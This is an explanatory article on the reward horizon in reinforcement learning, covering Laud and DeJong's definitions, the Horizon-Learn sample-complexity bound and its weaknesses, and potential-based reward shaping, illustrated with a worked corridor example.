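# The reward horizon: how the delay before an action can be judged affects the speed of reinforcement learning

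## What the reward horizon is

The reward horizon of a task is the number of decisions a learner must make after an action before the rewards received so far are enough to rank that action correctly by its effect on the whole task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) introduced it to explain why extra rewards can speed up such learning. Adam Laud then made it the ​centre of his doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The central claim of both works is that tasks with a short reward horizon are easy to learn, and that shortening the horizon makes learning faster. The word "horizon" also has several other meanings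 in reinforcement learning.

### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learner has to try actions to find out what reward they bring, because nobody tells it which action was right. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call trial-and-error search and delayed reward the field's two most important distinguishing features.

At each step the learner observes a state (in chess, the position on the board) and chooses an action (a move). It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and observes the next state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the textbook, gives the natural rewards for chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the mathematical model of such a task, made up of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which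 each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The current state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so the learner can choose well without remembering how it got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the learner's job is to find a good one.

An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. The return is the total reward that follows from some point in the episode. Researchers often discount it, which means that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t is

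G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

If γ is 1, every reward counts in full. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts at all.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the learner can expect on average if it takes that action and then follows a particular policy, usually the best one. A learner that knew the Q-values for the best policy could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, estimates these values from experience. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the new state. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, note that many of the field's successes used variants of the method, including a program that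 played Atari video games at a superhuman level.

The estimates converge on the true values, but the classic guarantee requires the learner to visit every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh (2002) pointed out in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that such a guarantee puts no limit on how many actions a learner needs before it performs well. The reward horizon is meant to explain what makes that number large or small.

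### Late and ambiguous feedback

A chess player who loses on move 60 may have made the decisive mistake on move 20. The credit assignment problem is to work out which earlier actions produced a later reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the feedback in most decision problems as noisy, delayed and nearly uninformative about causes.

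Laud's diagnosis is similar to theirs. He treats learning a policy as a set of labelling problems, in which each state, or each action in a state, needs its true value as a label. In supervised learning these labels are supplied, but here the learner has only the rewards that follow. Rewards are a poor substitute because they are ambiguous and delayed. They are ambiguous because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states and rewards. They are delayed because many decisions may separate an action from any good evidence about it.

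His example is backgammon with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else. A single number at the end of the game has to serve as evidence about every move in it, the blunders included. Dice make matters worse. Two dice can fall in 21 distinct ways, so three throws already allow 9,261 sequences of rolls before anyone counts the players' choices. As the delay grows, Laud argues, the number of states the learner might reach can grow exponentially, and a reliable estimate of an action's value may need exponentially more samples. (Whether the cost really grows that fast depends a good deal on how the learner goes about its work.)

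The conclusion of the thesis describes the reward horizon as the delay that separates an action from "an accurate judgment of its effects on a global scale". This delay is measured in decisions, which need not take a fixed amount of time, so a task with one choice per second and a task with one choice per day can have the same reward horizon. The judgment is accurate if the rewards collected so far put the available actions in the right order. A learner can then choose between them, even if most of the reward is still to come.

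Laud saw the idea as a computational counterpart of conditioning in animals. In operant conditioning, an animal does something more or less often because of what follows, as when a rat learns to press a lever that releases food. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another, regardless of its own actions. A reinforcer is the event that drives the learning, such as the food.

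### A corridor with two exits

For example, a learner starts in the first cell of a corridor. If it steps left, it leaves by a side door, earns 0.2, and the episode ends. If it steps right, it moves one cell along. Ten steps right bring it to the far end, where it earns 1 and the episode also ends. All other steps earn nothing. There is no discounting, and every episode stops after ten actions, so the learner earns the larger reward only if it steps right every time.

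The best policy is to keep going right. At the start, the Q-value of stepping right is 1 and the Q-value of stepping left is 0.2. But if the learner counts only the reward from its first step, left earns 0.2 and right earns nothing. No sequence of nine steps or fewer earns more than 0.2, and a learner that first steps right can earn that much only by turning round and walking back to the door. Going right comes out ahead only at ten steps, by 1 to 0.2. The reward horizon is therefore 10, even though the learner can earn a reward on its first step.

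That early reward hinders a learner that is just starting out. A learner that chooses left or right with equal probability leaves by the door on its first step in half of all episodes and reaches the far end in one episode out of 1,024. If a Q-learning program starts with all its estimates at zero, its estimate for left will soon become positive. If it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, it will then mostly leave by the door.

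Suppose the learner also gains 0.1 for each step right and loses 0.1 for each step back, while the reward at the door stays at 0.2. The subtraction stops the learner from accumulating bonuses by pacing back and forth. This is called reward shaping, which *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) defines as using supplemental rewards, inspired by animal training, to make a problem easier to learn. The table shows the total a learner has collected after walking steadily right, for comparison with the 0.2 at the door.

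| Steps right | No added reward | 0.1 per step | 0.3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

With 0.1 per step, two steps right earn only as much as the door and three earn more, so the reward horizon falls from 10 to 3. With 0.3 per step it falls to 1, because one step right earns more than one step left. The best policy is the same in all three versions of the task.

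In the version with 0.1 per step, the learner gets a reward for its first step in the right direction and another at every step after that. But after one step the total is still higher for the door, by 0.2 to 0.1. So the horizon measures when feedback becomes accurate, which may be well after it first arrives. In chess, for example, a program that earned points for capturing pieces would get feedback within a few moves, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that it might learn to take pieces even at the cost of the game.

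The horizon also depends on the rewards for the alternatives. If the reward at the door is 0.35, the same bonuses shorten the horizon less, to 4 with 0.1 per step and to 2 with 0.3 per step. The horizon depends on the state as well. In the original corridor, one step is enough to judge an action in the last cell, but ten are necessary in the first. Laud's definition requires the horizon to be long enough for every state that a good policy visits, so the horizon for the whole corridor task is ten.

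Randomness in the rewards can also slow learning, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the reward horizon. Suppose the door gave a random reward, which was 1 on one visit in five on average and 0 otherwise. The average reward would still be 0.2, and the horizon would still be 10 because Laud's thesis defines it using average rewards. But the learner would need many visits to estimate that average. A short reward horizon means that the evidence comes soon, but one observation may not be enough.

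### Other things called a horizon

Researchers who write about "the horizon" of a reinforcement-learning task usually mean something other than the reward horizon, often the task length, which Laud and DeJong define as the maximum number of actions that any policy may execute. In the corridor, the task length is always 10, but the reward horizon is 10, 3 or 1 depending on the bonuses. Laud and DeJong treat the task length as an upper limit on the reward horizon. When the two are equal, the information needed to choose an action may not arrive until the end of the task. When the reward horizon is 1, the feedback from a single step is enough.

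The discount horizon depends only on γ. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). When γ is 0.99, this is 100, the same total as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1. People therefore describe such a learner as having a horizon of about 100 steps. This is only a rule of thumb, since a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value.

The reward horizon can be longer than the discount horizon. In the corridor without bonuses, setting γ to 0.85 gives a discount horizon of about 6.7 steps. The prize at the far end is then worth 0.85⁹, or about 0.23, when the learner sets out. That is still more than the 0.2 for leaving by the door, so going right is still the best choice, and the learner still needs ten steps of rewards to tell. If γ is lowered to 0.8, the prize is worth only 0.13 and leaving by the door becomes the best policy. One step is enough to reveal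 this, so the reward horizon drops from 10 to 1. The feedback has not improved; the heavier discount has replaced the original problem with an easier one that has a different answer. A short reward horizon is therefore not, by itself, good evidence of progress on the task one cares about.

Kearns and Singh define a further quantity, the ε-horizon time. This is the number of steps after which all the remaining discounted reward can come to no more than some small amount ε. If no single reward exceeds R_max on average, then everything after step T is worth at most γᵀR_max/(1−γ), and requiring this to be no larger than ε leads to their formula:

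T ≥ (1/(1−γ)) log(R_max/(ε(1−γ)))

With γ at 0.99, R_max at 1 and ε at 0.1, the ε-horizon time is about 691 steps, nearly seven times the discount horizon. Rewards after that time can add at most ε to the discounted return, even in the worst case, where each of them is as large as possible.

The reward horizon requires much less than that. Much of the reward may still lie ahead, as long as the rewards already collected are enough to identify an action that is also good for the task as a whole. In his thesis, where episodes need not have a fixed maximum length, Laud therefore sets the upper limit of the reward horizon at the ε-horizon time. In a task at that limit, no algorithm could identify the best action before seeing everything that might significantly affect the return. For the corridor with γ at 0.85 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives an ε-horizon time of 28 steps, far longer than an episode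 can last. A bonus of 0.1 per step would reduce the reward horizon from 10 to 3, and a bonus of 0.3 would reduce it to 1. Either bonus would slightly increase the ε-horizon time, because it raises the largest reward.

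## The formal definition and the proof about learning time

Adding up rewards is enough to find the reward horizon of the corridor, where nothing is random and the learner has only two actions. In most tasks, outcomes are random, some actions are almost equally good, and many states hardly matter. Laud and DeJong gave a definition for such tasks in 2003, and Laud replaced it in his thesis a year later. Each definition is used in a proof about Horizon-Learn, a simple algorithm that is given the reward horizon and uses it to decide how far ahead to explore. The proof is the main theoretical argument that a shorter reward horizon makes learning faster.

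### Critical regions and local problems

In Laud's example, a tennis player does not practise returning a smash while facing backwards, because a good player never gets into that position, even though it is possible. Both definitions therefore cover only the states that good play leads to. In the 2003 paper, this set is the "ideal critical region", which contains every state the learner may reach from the start by following the optimal policy. If nothing in the task is random, the region is a single path. Randomness widens it, because the optimal policy can then lead to many different states.

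The thesis relaxes this slightly. Several policies may be nearly as good as the best one, and they may visit different states. A critical region is now the set of states that one near-optimal policy may reach, where a policy is near-optimal if its expected return is within some tolerance ε of the best possible. The learner needs to master only one such region.

For each state s in the region, there is a local problem in which the agent starts at s and stops after H actions. V_H(s) is the highest expected total reward from those H actions, and Q_H(s, a) is the highest expected total if the first action is a. V(s) and Q(s, a) are the corresponding values for the whole task. So V_H(s) − Q_H(s, a) is the expected reward lost over the next H steps by taking action a first, and V(s) − Q(s, a) is the expected reward lost over the whole task.

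### The 2003 and 2004 definitions

Under the 2003 definition, a task has a reward horizon of H if it meets two conditions. Solving the H-step local problem at any state in the ideal critical region must yield the optimal first action for the whole task, with at most a chance δ of failure. There must also be an upper bound on the following ratio of noise to gap, which Laud and DeJong call the variance-mean ratio:

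√(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the return from the best H-step policy, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of a competing policy.

The ratio determines how many runs the learner needs to tell the two policies apart. Suppose both returns have a standard deviation of 1. If the means differ by 1, six runs of each policy are enough to pick the better one with 95% confidence. If they differ by 0.1, the learner needs about 540 runs of each, and if they differ by 0.01, about 54,000. Without a bound on the ratio, the number of runs needed could be arbitrarily large, even if the evidence from each run arrives within H steps.

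But the condition is awkward because the ratio can be infinite even when a learner would lose nothing by confusing two policies. On a grid with noisy rewards, for example, going up and then right may be exactly as good as going right and then up, which makes the gap between the two policies zero. The ratio also covers policies that begin with the same action as the best policy and differ only later, although the learner only has to choose a first action.

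The 2004 definition has a single condition. A task has a reward horizon of H if, for every state s in a critical region, any way of choosing an action â that satisfies

V_H(s) − Q_H(s, â) ≤ ε with probability 1 − δ

also satisfies

V(s) − Q(s, â) ≤ 2ε with probability 1 − 2δ.

In words, an action that is nearly the best over H steps must also be nearly the best for the whole task. Laud doubles ε and δ only to leave some margin between the judgment over H steps and the judgment over the whole task.

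The noise condition is unnecessary because the learner no longer has to distinguish between policies that are almost equal. Its only mistake is to choose a policy that is worse than the best by more than ε, so the gap in any comparison that matters is at least ε. If no reward exceeds r in absolute value, an H-step return lies between −Hr and Hr, so its standard deviation is at most Hr. The ratio from the 2003 definition therefore cannot exceed √2·Hr/ε in these comparisons, and there is no need to assume a bound on it.

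The drawback is that the reward horizon now depends on the tolerance. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.1 per step, three steps right earn 0.3 and the door earns 0.2. With ε at 0.05, the door falls outside the tolerance and the horizon is 3, as before. With ε at 0.1, the horizon rises to 4 because the door counts as a near-optimal local choice, even though taking it lowers the learner's total reward by 1.8. A very loose tolerance reduces the horizon instead. In the original corridor, the worst possible decision lowers the total reward by 1, so with ε at 0.5 every action is acceptable and the horizon is 1.

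The definition also doesn't imply that looking further ahead always helps. Suppose each step right earns 0.1, while a step left earns nothing but leads to a single reward of 0.5 one step later. If going right is better in the long run, counting one step of reward ranks the two actions correctly, but counting two steps ranks them wrongly, and the ranking stays wrong or tied until the sixth step. The smallest workable H is therefore 1, even though a learner that counted three steps would wrongly go left.

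*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a similar quantity, the "h-step optimality gap", to measure how informative a reward is. The gap is how much an action gives up over h steps, assuming the learner follows a fixed policy after its first action. Laud instead assumes the best possible play over the H steps.

### How Horizon-Learn works

Horizon-Learn starts with a random policy and treats every state as unknown. Whenever it reaches an unknown state, it runs an H-step policy that it has not yet tried often enough from there. Once it has tried every H-step policy often enough from that state, it selects the first action of the policy with the highest average return and marks the state as known. From then on, it always takes that action in that state.

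The learner thus works forward one step at a time and never has to plan the whole walk at once. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.1 and H set to 3, it tries all eight sequences of three actions from the first cell. Three steps right score highest, so it settles on going right there. Every later episode begins with that step, and the learner repeats the search from the second cell.

The algorithm stops after enough consecutive episodes that visit only known states. Some states in the critical region may still be unknown at that point, but they must be rare, since the learner did not come across them in any of those episodes.

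### The number of visits to one state

Laud and DeJong's 2003 paper uses the central limit theorem to work out how often is "often enough". The theorem treats averages as normally distributed, which is only approximately true for small samples. Laud's thesis instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for samples of any size. If n independent random numbers lie between −1 and 1 and each have a mean of zero, the chance that their average is −t or below is at most exp(−nt²/2).

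Suppose one H-step policy is better than another by at least ε, and each is run n times. Let D be the better policy's return minus the worse one's on a given pair of runs. Each return lies between −Hr and Hr, so D lies between −2Hr and 2Hr and differs from its mean by at most 4Hr. Subtracting the mean from D and dividing by 4Hr therefore gives a number between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero.

The learner picks the wrong policy only if the average of D is zero or less. For that to happen, the average of the rescaled numbers has to fall to −ε/(4Hr) or below. Putting t = ε/(4Hr) into Hoeffding's inequality gives

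chance of error ≤ exp(−nε²/(32H²r²))

and the chance is no more than δ if

n ≥ (32H²r²/ε²) · ln(1/δ).

With m policies to compare, any of the m − 1 others might wrongly come out on top. Laud allows each of them an equal share of δ, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln((m − 1)/δ), and then rounds m − 1 up to m. He puts the number of H-step policies at b^(H−1)|A|^H, where |A| is the number of actions and b is the largest number of different states that one action can lead to. Multiplying the number of policies by the runs that each one needs gives the number of visits to a state before it becomes known:

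visits = b^(H−1)|A|^H · (32H²r²/ε²) · ln(b^(H−1)|A|^H/δ)

The table evaluates this for r = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 in a task with four actions and no randomness in where they lead (b = 1).

| Reward horizon H | Policies | Runs of each policy | Visits to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 140 | 560 |
| 2 | 16 | 740 | 11,800 |
| 3 | 64 | 2,060 | 132,000 |
| 4 | 256 | 4,370 | 1.12 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7,940 | 8.13 million |

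Cutting the horizon from 5 to 1 reduces the number of visits by a factor of about 14,500. Most of the reduction comes from having fewer policies, since their number quadruples with each extra step. The rest comes from the narrower spread of shorter returns. A tolerance of 1 is loose when no reward exceeds 1. Lowering the tolerance, ε, to 0.1 would make the numbers of runs and visits 100 times larger.

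A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, which Laud uses elsewhere in the thesis, would reduce the constant from 32 to 8. But under the 2004 definition, a local error of ε can become a global error of up to 2ε. To keep the global error within ε, the learner has to halve its local tolerance, which multiplies the constant by four and brings it back to 32.

### From one state to the whole task

Let K be the number of visits needed per state, C the number of states the learner must make known, and N the number of successive episodes in the final run. Laud's bound on the total is then roughly

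episodes ≤ C · (K/p) · ln(4CK/δ) + (N/α) · ln(4/δ).

The first term is the time needed to learn, where p is the probability of reaching the least likely of the C states in a given episode. The second is the time needed to confirm that the policy is good, where α is the chance that the next N episodes will visit only known states.

This formula does not include the total number of states in the task. On a grid of a million cells where the best route crosses 60, C is 60. The learner leaves the route when it tries bad policies, and because it continues from wherever each trial ends, it may stay off the route for the rest of the episode. But the bound counts episodes, so a long detour adds no more to it than a short one. Once the learner has settled every cell on the route, it follows the route without needing to explore the rest of the grid. The classic guarantee for Q-learning, by contrast,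 requires visits to every cell.

An earlier method had already achieved independence from the number of states. *Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search* (2013) describes this method, sparse sampling, by Kearns and colleagues, which also searches a local problem to a fixed depth. It tries each action a fixed number of times at every state it meets, and that number does not depend on how many states the task has. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the computation required is of the order of (|A|/ε)^H, so it grows exponentially with the depth H. This depth is the ε-horizon time, not the reward horizon, and can be hundreds of steps. Sparse sampling also needs a simulator that the learner can start from any state.

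Laud and DeJong add that the search can stop much earlier if the rewards are informative, whatever the discount factor. Malik, Pacchiano and colleagues later proved, in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* (2021), that efficient learning is possible under a related condition, the effective planning window, which limits how far ahead a learner needs to plan.

The guarantee for the whole task requires much more experience than the table shows. Small errors at each step add up over an episode, so Laud allows each state only a small share of the total tolerance, about ε(1 − γ)/5. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, that share is 0.002, and K grows by a factor of about 249,000. A state with a reward horizon of 1 then needs some 140 million visits instead of 560. The final run is also long, with N at about 2.5 million consecutive episodes when r is 1 and δ is 0.05.

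### Problems with the bound

The count of policies is wrong for most random tasks. If b is 1, a policy is a sequence of H actions, and the formula correctly gives |A|^H of them. If an action can lead to several states, a policy has to specify what to do in each. With two actions, two possible outcomes for each action, and three steps, a policy needs one decision at the start, two at the second step (one for each outcome) and four at the third. These seven decisions have two options each, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. Laud's formula gives 32 because it counts the possible sequences of actions and outcomes.

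For H = 3, with r, ε and δ as in the table, the correct count raises the visits modestly, from about 60,000 to 289,000. But that count grows far faster than the formula's. With five steps it is 2³¹, or about two billion policies, compared with Laud's 512. For a learner that tries every policy separately, the stated bound therefore fails when b is 2 or more, unless many of the outcomes lead to the same states.

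The error can be fixed, though not for Horizon-Learn as Laud describes it. A learner could choose its H actions at random and count each run as evidence about every policy that would have made the same choices. With two actions and three steps, one run in eight agrees with any given policy, so about 18,000 visits would be enough on average. The number of policies then matters only through its logarithm, and the number of visits needed again grows roughly as (b|A|)^H. It still doesn't depend on the total number of states, because none of this involves states outside the local problem.

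A more serious difficulty is that C and 1/p in the formula can be very large even when the reward horizon is 1, so the length and randomness of a task can still make learning slow. Suppose a fair coin is flipped 20 times in a game, every sequence of heads and tails leads to a different position, and the learner has to choose an action in each. There are about a million such positions, and each occurs in about one episode in a million, so C and 1/p are both above a million. In principle the learner may skip rare states, but the length of the final run severely limits this. For an even chance of completing 2.5 million episodes without meeting an unknown state, all the skipped states together must turn up in no more than about one episode in 3.6 million.

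The 2004 definition is also too weak for the proof. It requires H to work throughout "a critical region", but a task may have several. If two routes are equally good and only one has a short reward horizon, Horizon-Learn might take the other, where H steps of reward are misleading. The proof holds only if H works along every near-optimal route the learner might take.

Horizon-Learn takes H as an input, but calculating H from its definition requires the values of actions in the whole task, which would already be enough to determine the best policy. Laud suggests trying H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which multiplies the bound by at most the true horizon. This works only with an outside test of whether a policy is good enough, because the algorithm cannot detect when H is too small. In the original corridor, a learner with H set to 2 would value the door at 0.2 and everything else at zero. It would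 mark the first cell as known and leave by the door in every episode. Since it would never meet an unknown state again, it would stop and return a policy that earns a fifth of the available reward.

Finally, the result is an upper bound for one wasteful algorithm. Laud says it has "an expensive sampling cost", because the learner shares no information between local problems. In the original corridor, where H is 10, the formula with ε at 0.1 gives about 3.3 billion visits to the first cell. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, H is 4 and the figure drops to about 5.7 million. But the corridor has only 1,024 sequences of ten actions and nothing in it is random, so a learner could find the best sequence by trying each one once. The drop shows that Horizon-Learn benefits from a shorter horizon, but it is little evidence of how much a better learner would gain.

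In the worst case, learning time grows exponentially with the length of the task, whatever the algorithm. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) considered tasks that work like a combination lock, where exactly one sequence of T actions earns a reward. They proved that for any algorithm, there is such a task in which it must try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of finding the right one.

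Laud concedes that many tasks are not like that. On a grid where the learner can move in four directions, only 2H² + 2H + 1 cells lie within H steps of any starting point. For H = 10 that is 221 cells, while there are over a million ten-step policies. Many policies pass through the same cells, but Horizon-Learn learns about those cells afresh for each policy. Laud suggests that an algorithm that collected information about states instead of policies could learn such tasks in polynomial time, although it would be harder to decide when a state is known. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) does something similar for planning with a simulator by reusing sampled states across different paths. Its error guarantees depend only polynomially on the planning horizon if the task meets certain conditions, including enough overlap between the states that different actions lead to.

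## Shortening the horizon with added rewards

Adding rewards can shorten a task's reward horizon, as the bonuses in the corridor did, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose the door gave a reward of 1.5, so that leaving at once was better than walking to the far end for a reward of 1. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, walking right gives a total of 2.0, so a learner that maximises its reward will walk right, even though leaving at once is better under the original rewards.

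### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns a shaping reward on top of the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

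Moving to a state with a higher potential generally earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)) + γ(γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)) + … + γ^(N−1)(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. The learner's choices cannot affect the first, Φ(s_0). In a task that never ends, the last term vanishes because its factor γ^N shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

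If episodes do end, γ^N Φ(s_N) depends on where the learner finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the learner gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, even if it ends because time has run out, while a state the learner passes through keeps its usual potential.

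*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) shows when a designer can safely skip this correction. When the learner only has to reach a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach it before the time limit. In other tasks, the best policy stays the best if episodes are long enough, because discounting makes the leftover potential negligible. For example, if γ is 0.99, no reward exceeds 1, no potential exceeds 100, and the best policy beats the second best by 1, the paper's formula requires episodes of at least 528 steps.

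The corridor bonuses break Grześ's rule because they amount to a potential that rises by 0.1 per cell and is still 1.0 at the far end, not zero. If the potential there is set to zero, the last step right cancels the 0.9 that the learner has gained in bonuses, and the whole walk earns 1 again. Leaving is then the best policy again when the door's reward is 1.5. The reward horizon with the door at 0.2 is still 3, because three steps right still earn 0.3, more than the door's 0.2.

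The theorem holds for any potential, including one that hinders learning. If the potential fell by 0.1 with each cell, the learner would lose 0.1 on every step towards the far end and recover the total on the last step. The best policy would be the same and the reward horizon would still be 10, but early in training the rewards would favour leaving by the door even more. As Laud points out, Ng and colleagues demonstrated faster learning in experiments but did not analyse which potentials produce it.

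### Opportunity value

Laud proposes choosing shaping rewards that make the reward horizon short. He says a shaping reward "induces" a horizon of H only if actions that are nearly the best over H steps with shaping are also nearly the best in the original task. Without this condition, a designer could get a horizon of 1 by attaching an enormous reward to an action picked at random, but the resulting policy would be useless.

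The ideal shaping reward, in his account, is the opportunity value of a move:

γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for the original task, so this is potential-based shaping with V as the potential. If R_i is the task's own reward for step i, a learner that takes any n steps collects

Σ γ^i (R_i + γV(s_{i+1}) − V(s_i)) = [Σ γ^i R_i + γ^n V(s_n)] − V(s_0)

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. The part in square brackets is the true value of the path. It consists of the rewards along the way plus what a perfect player could expect to earn from the last state onwards. V(s_0) is the same for every path from s_0, so subtracting it cannot change their order.

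When n is 1, the average total for action a is Q(s, a) − V(s). This is zero for the best action and negative for any other, by the amount that action loses over the whole task. An action within ε of the best after one step is therefore within ε of the best overall. The definition allows 2ε, so the reward horizon is 1.

In the original corridor, every cell on the route to the far end has a value of 1. Each step right earns 0, including the last, where the prize of 1 cancels the drop in potential. Leaving by the door earns 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The agent therefore needs only one step in each direction to choose between the two directions.

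This works because of the leftover potential that causes trouble at the end of an episode. When the learner stops adding up rewards after n steps, the task continues, and the potential of the last state stands in for the rewards still to come.

Laud also considers multiplying the combined reward by a constant k and expects this to make the differences between actions easier to detect. But it enlarges the noise by the same factor, so the learner needs just as many samples to tell two actions apart. Scaling can still help against errors that don't grow with k, such as bad initial estimates in Q-learning, and Laud deliberately used bad initial estimates in his experiment on scaling.

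Opportunity value is difficult to use because it requires V for every state. A designer who knew V, and where each action leads, could already find the best action by looking one step ahead. Laud accepts that nobody could use opportunity value in an interesting task, and treats it as something to approximate.

### Subgoals and learned potentials

His first approximation requires V only at selected states, the subgoals. Every other state gets V_min, the lowest value of any state in the task. If a path ends at a subgoal after n steps, the learner credits it with its true value. If it ends elsewhere, the learner undervalues it by γ^n (V(s_n) − V_min). Laud's error term is the average undervaluation when the learner follows the best policy from s:

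error(s, n) = γ^n E[(1 − sg(s_n))(V(s_n) − V_min)]

The function sg is 1 at a subgoal and 0 elsewhere. If the error is at most ε for every state in a critical region, the subgoals induce a horizon of n. This follows because shaping makes the best action look at most ε worse than it is and never makes any action look better than it is. So an action that appears to be within ε of the best is actually at most 2ε worse.

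A few subgoals are therefore enough if the best policy nearly always lands on one after n steps. Randomness makes this harder, because even the best policy is less likely to hit a distant subgoal exactly. But the factor γ^n shrinks the error as n grows. Once n reaches the ε-horizon time, discounting alone makes the error small enough that the designer needs no subgoals.

Spacing the subgoals n steps apart is not enough, because the error depends on where the learner is after exactly n steps. Suppose a corridor has subgoals three, six and nine steps from the start, each with a potential of 1, and all other cells have a potential of 0. From the first cell, three steps right earn 1 and the door earns 0.2, so the learner goes right. From the second cell, three steps right overshoot the subgoal and earn 0 in total, while walking back and out of the door still earns 0.2, so the learner leaves.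 Looking two steps ahead from the second cell would give the correct choice. Laud's wording may allow n to vary from state to state, but Horizon-Learn uses a single H throughout. For future work, he suggests spreading approximate values over the area around each subgoal to deal with random drift. This would also help here.

A designer who accepts a larger error ε can use fewer subgoals or a shorter horizon, so the learner finishes sooner but may end up with a worse policy. This trade-off applies to a learner like Horizon-Learn, which permanently chooses an action after looking H steps ahead. Q-learning keeps revising its estimates and still converges on the best policy because the subgoal rewards are potential-based, though badly placed subgoals slow it down.

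Laud's second approximation, approximate subgoals, doesn't need true values. The designer sets the potential above the true value for subgoals and below it for all other states. The horizon is guaranteed to be n only if the best policy is always at a subgoal after n steps and no other policy ever is. Few tasks meet this condition exactly, so Laud suggests coming as close as possible, and notes that raising the subgoals' potentials can partly make up for violations.

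In dynamic shaping, the learner works out the potentials during training. They all start at zero, and the designer supplies only a verdict on each stretch of path between subgoals, which is 1 for progress, 0 for no change and −1 for a setback. When the learner reaches a subgoal s′, n steps after leaving s_0, it adjusts Φ(s′) part of the way towards satisfying

γ^n Φ(s′) − Φ(s_0) = verdict × Δ

where Δ is a fixed positive amount. On a grid with the goal in the top right corner, the designer may need to specify only that moving up or right is progress. The potentials have to settle quickly, or the learner will be chasing a moving target. The verdicts must also be consistent. If moving from A to B and from B to A both count as progress, the two potentials will rise without limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*,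 cite later work showing that the best policy is safe even while the potential changes.

A variant of dynamic shaping rates each move using a formula with a few adjustable numbers. For Laud's simulated walking machine, these numbers were the intended sizes of its sideways rocking and leg swing. Such rewards may not be potential-based and could change which policy is best, so Laud withholds them until the numbers have settled.

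### The learner's starting estimates

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that adding the potential to a Q-learning program's initial estimates has the same effect as potential-based shaping, without any added rewards. Suppose one learner starts with estimates Q_0(s, a) and receives shaping rewards, while a second starts with Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none. If both have the same experiences, each update changes their estimates by the same amount, because the potentials added through the first learner's rewards are already in the second learner's estimates. The second learner's estimates therefore stay higher by Φ(s) for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, so the two learners behave identically.

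Giving a Q-learning program opportunity value as an added reward is therefore the same as starting its estimate for every action in a state s at V(s). In a task without randomness, the first update of an action's estimate then moves it directly towards its true value, without waiting for information about later rewards to spread back through earlier states. This supports Laud's claim that one step of feedback is enough.

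But the equivalence also shows that the starting estimates matter as much as the added rewards. Wiewiora cites results for tasks where the learner must reach a goal. If its estimates start too low, it may need exponentially many steps to find the goal for the first time. Estimates that start too high keep the number of steps polynomial, provided the task has no randomness.

Müller and Kudenko tested this with the true values as the potential, so the reward horizon was 1 in every run. The learner had to cross a grid of 25 by 25 cells. When its estimates started at −1 or at 1, it failed to converge within 100,000 steps. It converged quickly from 0, although its performance took longer to stabilise, and it did best from 0.01. (Their explanation is that untried actions should look slightly worse than the best one, which would fit −0.01 better.)

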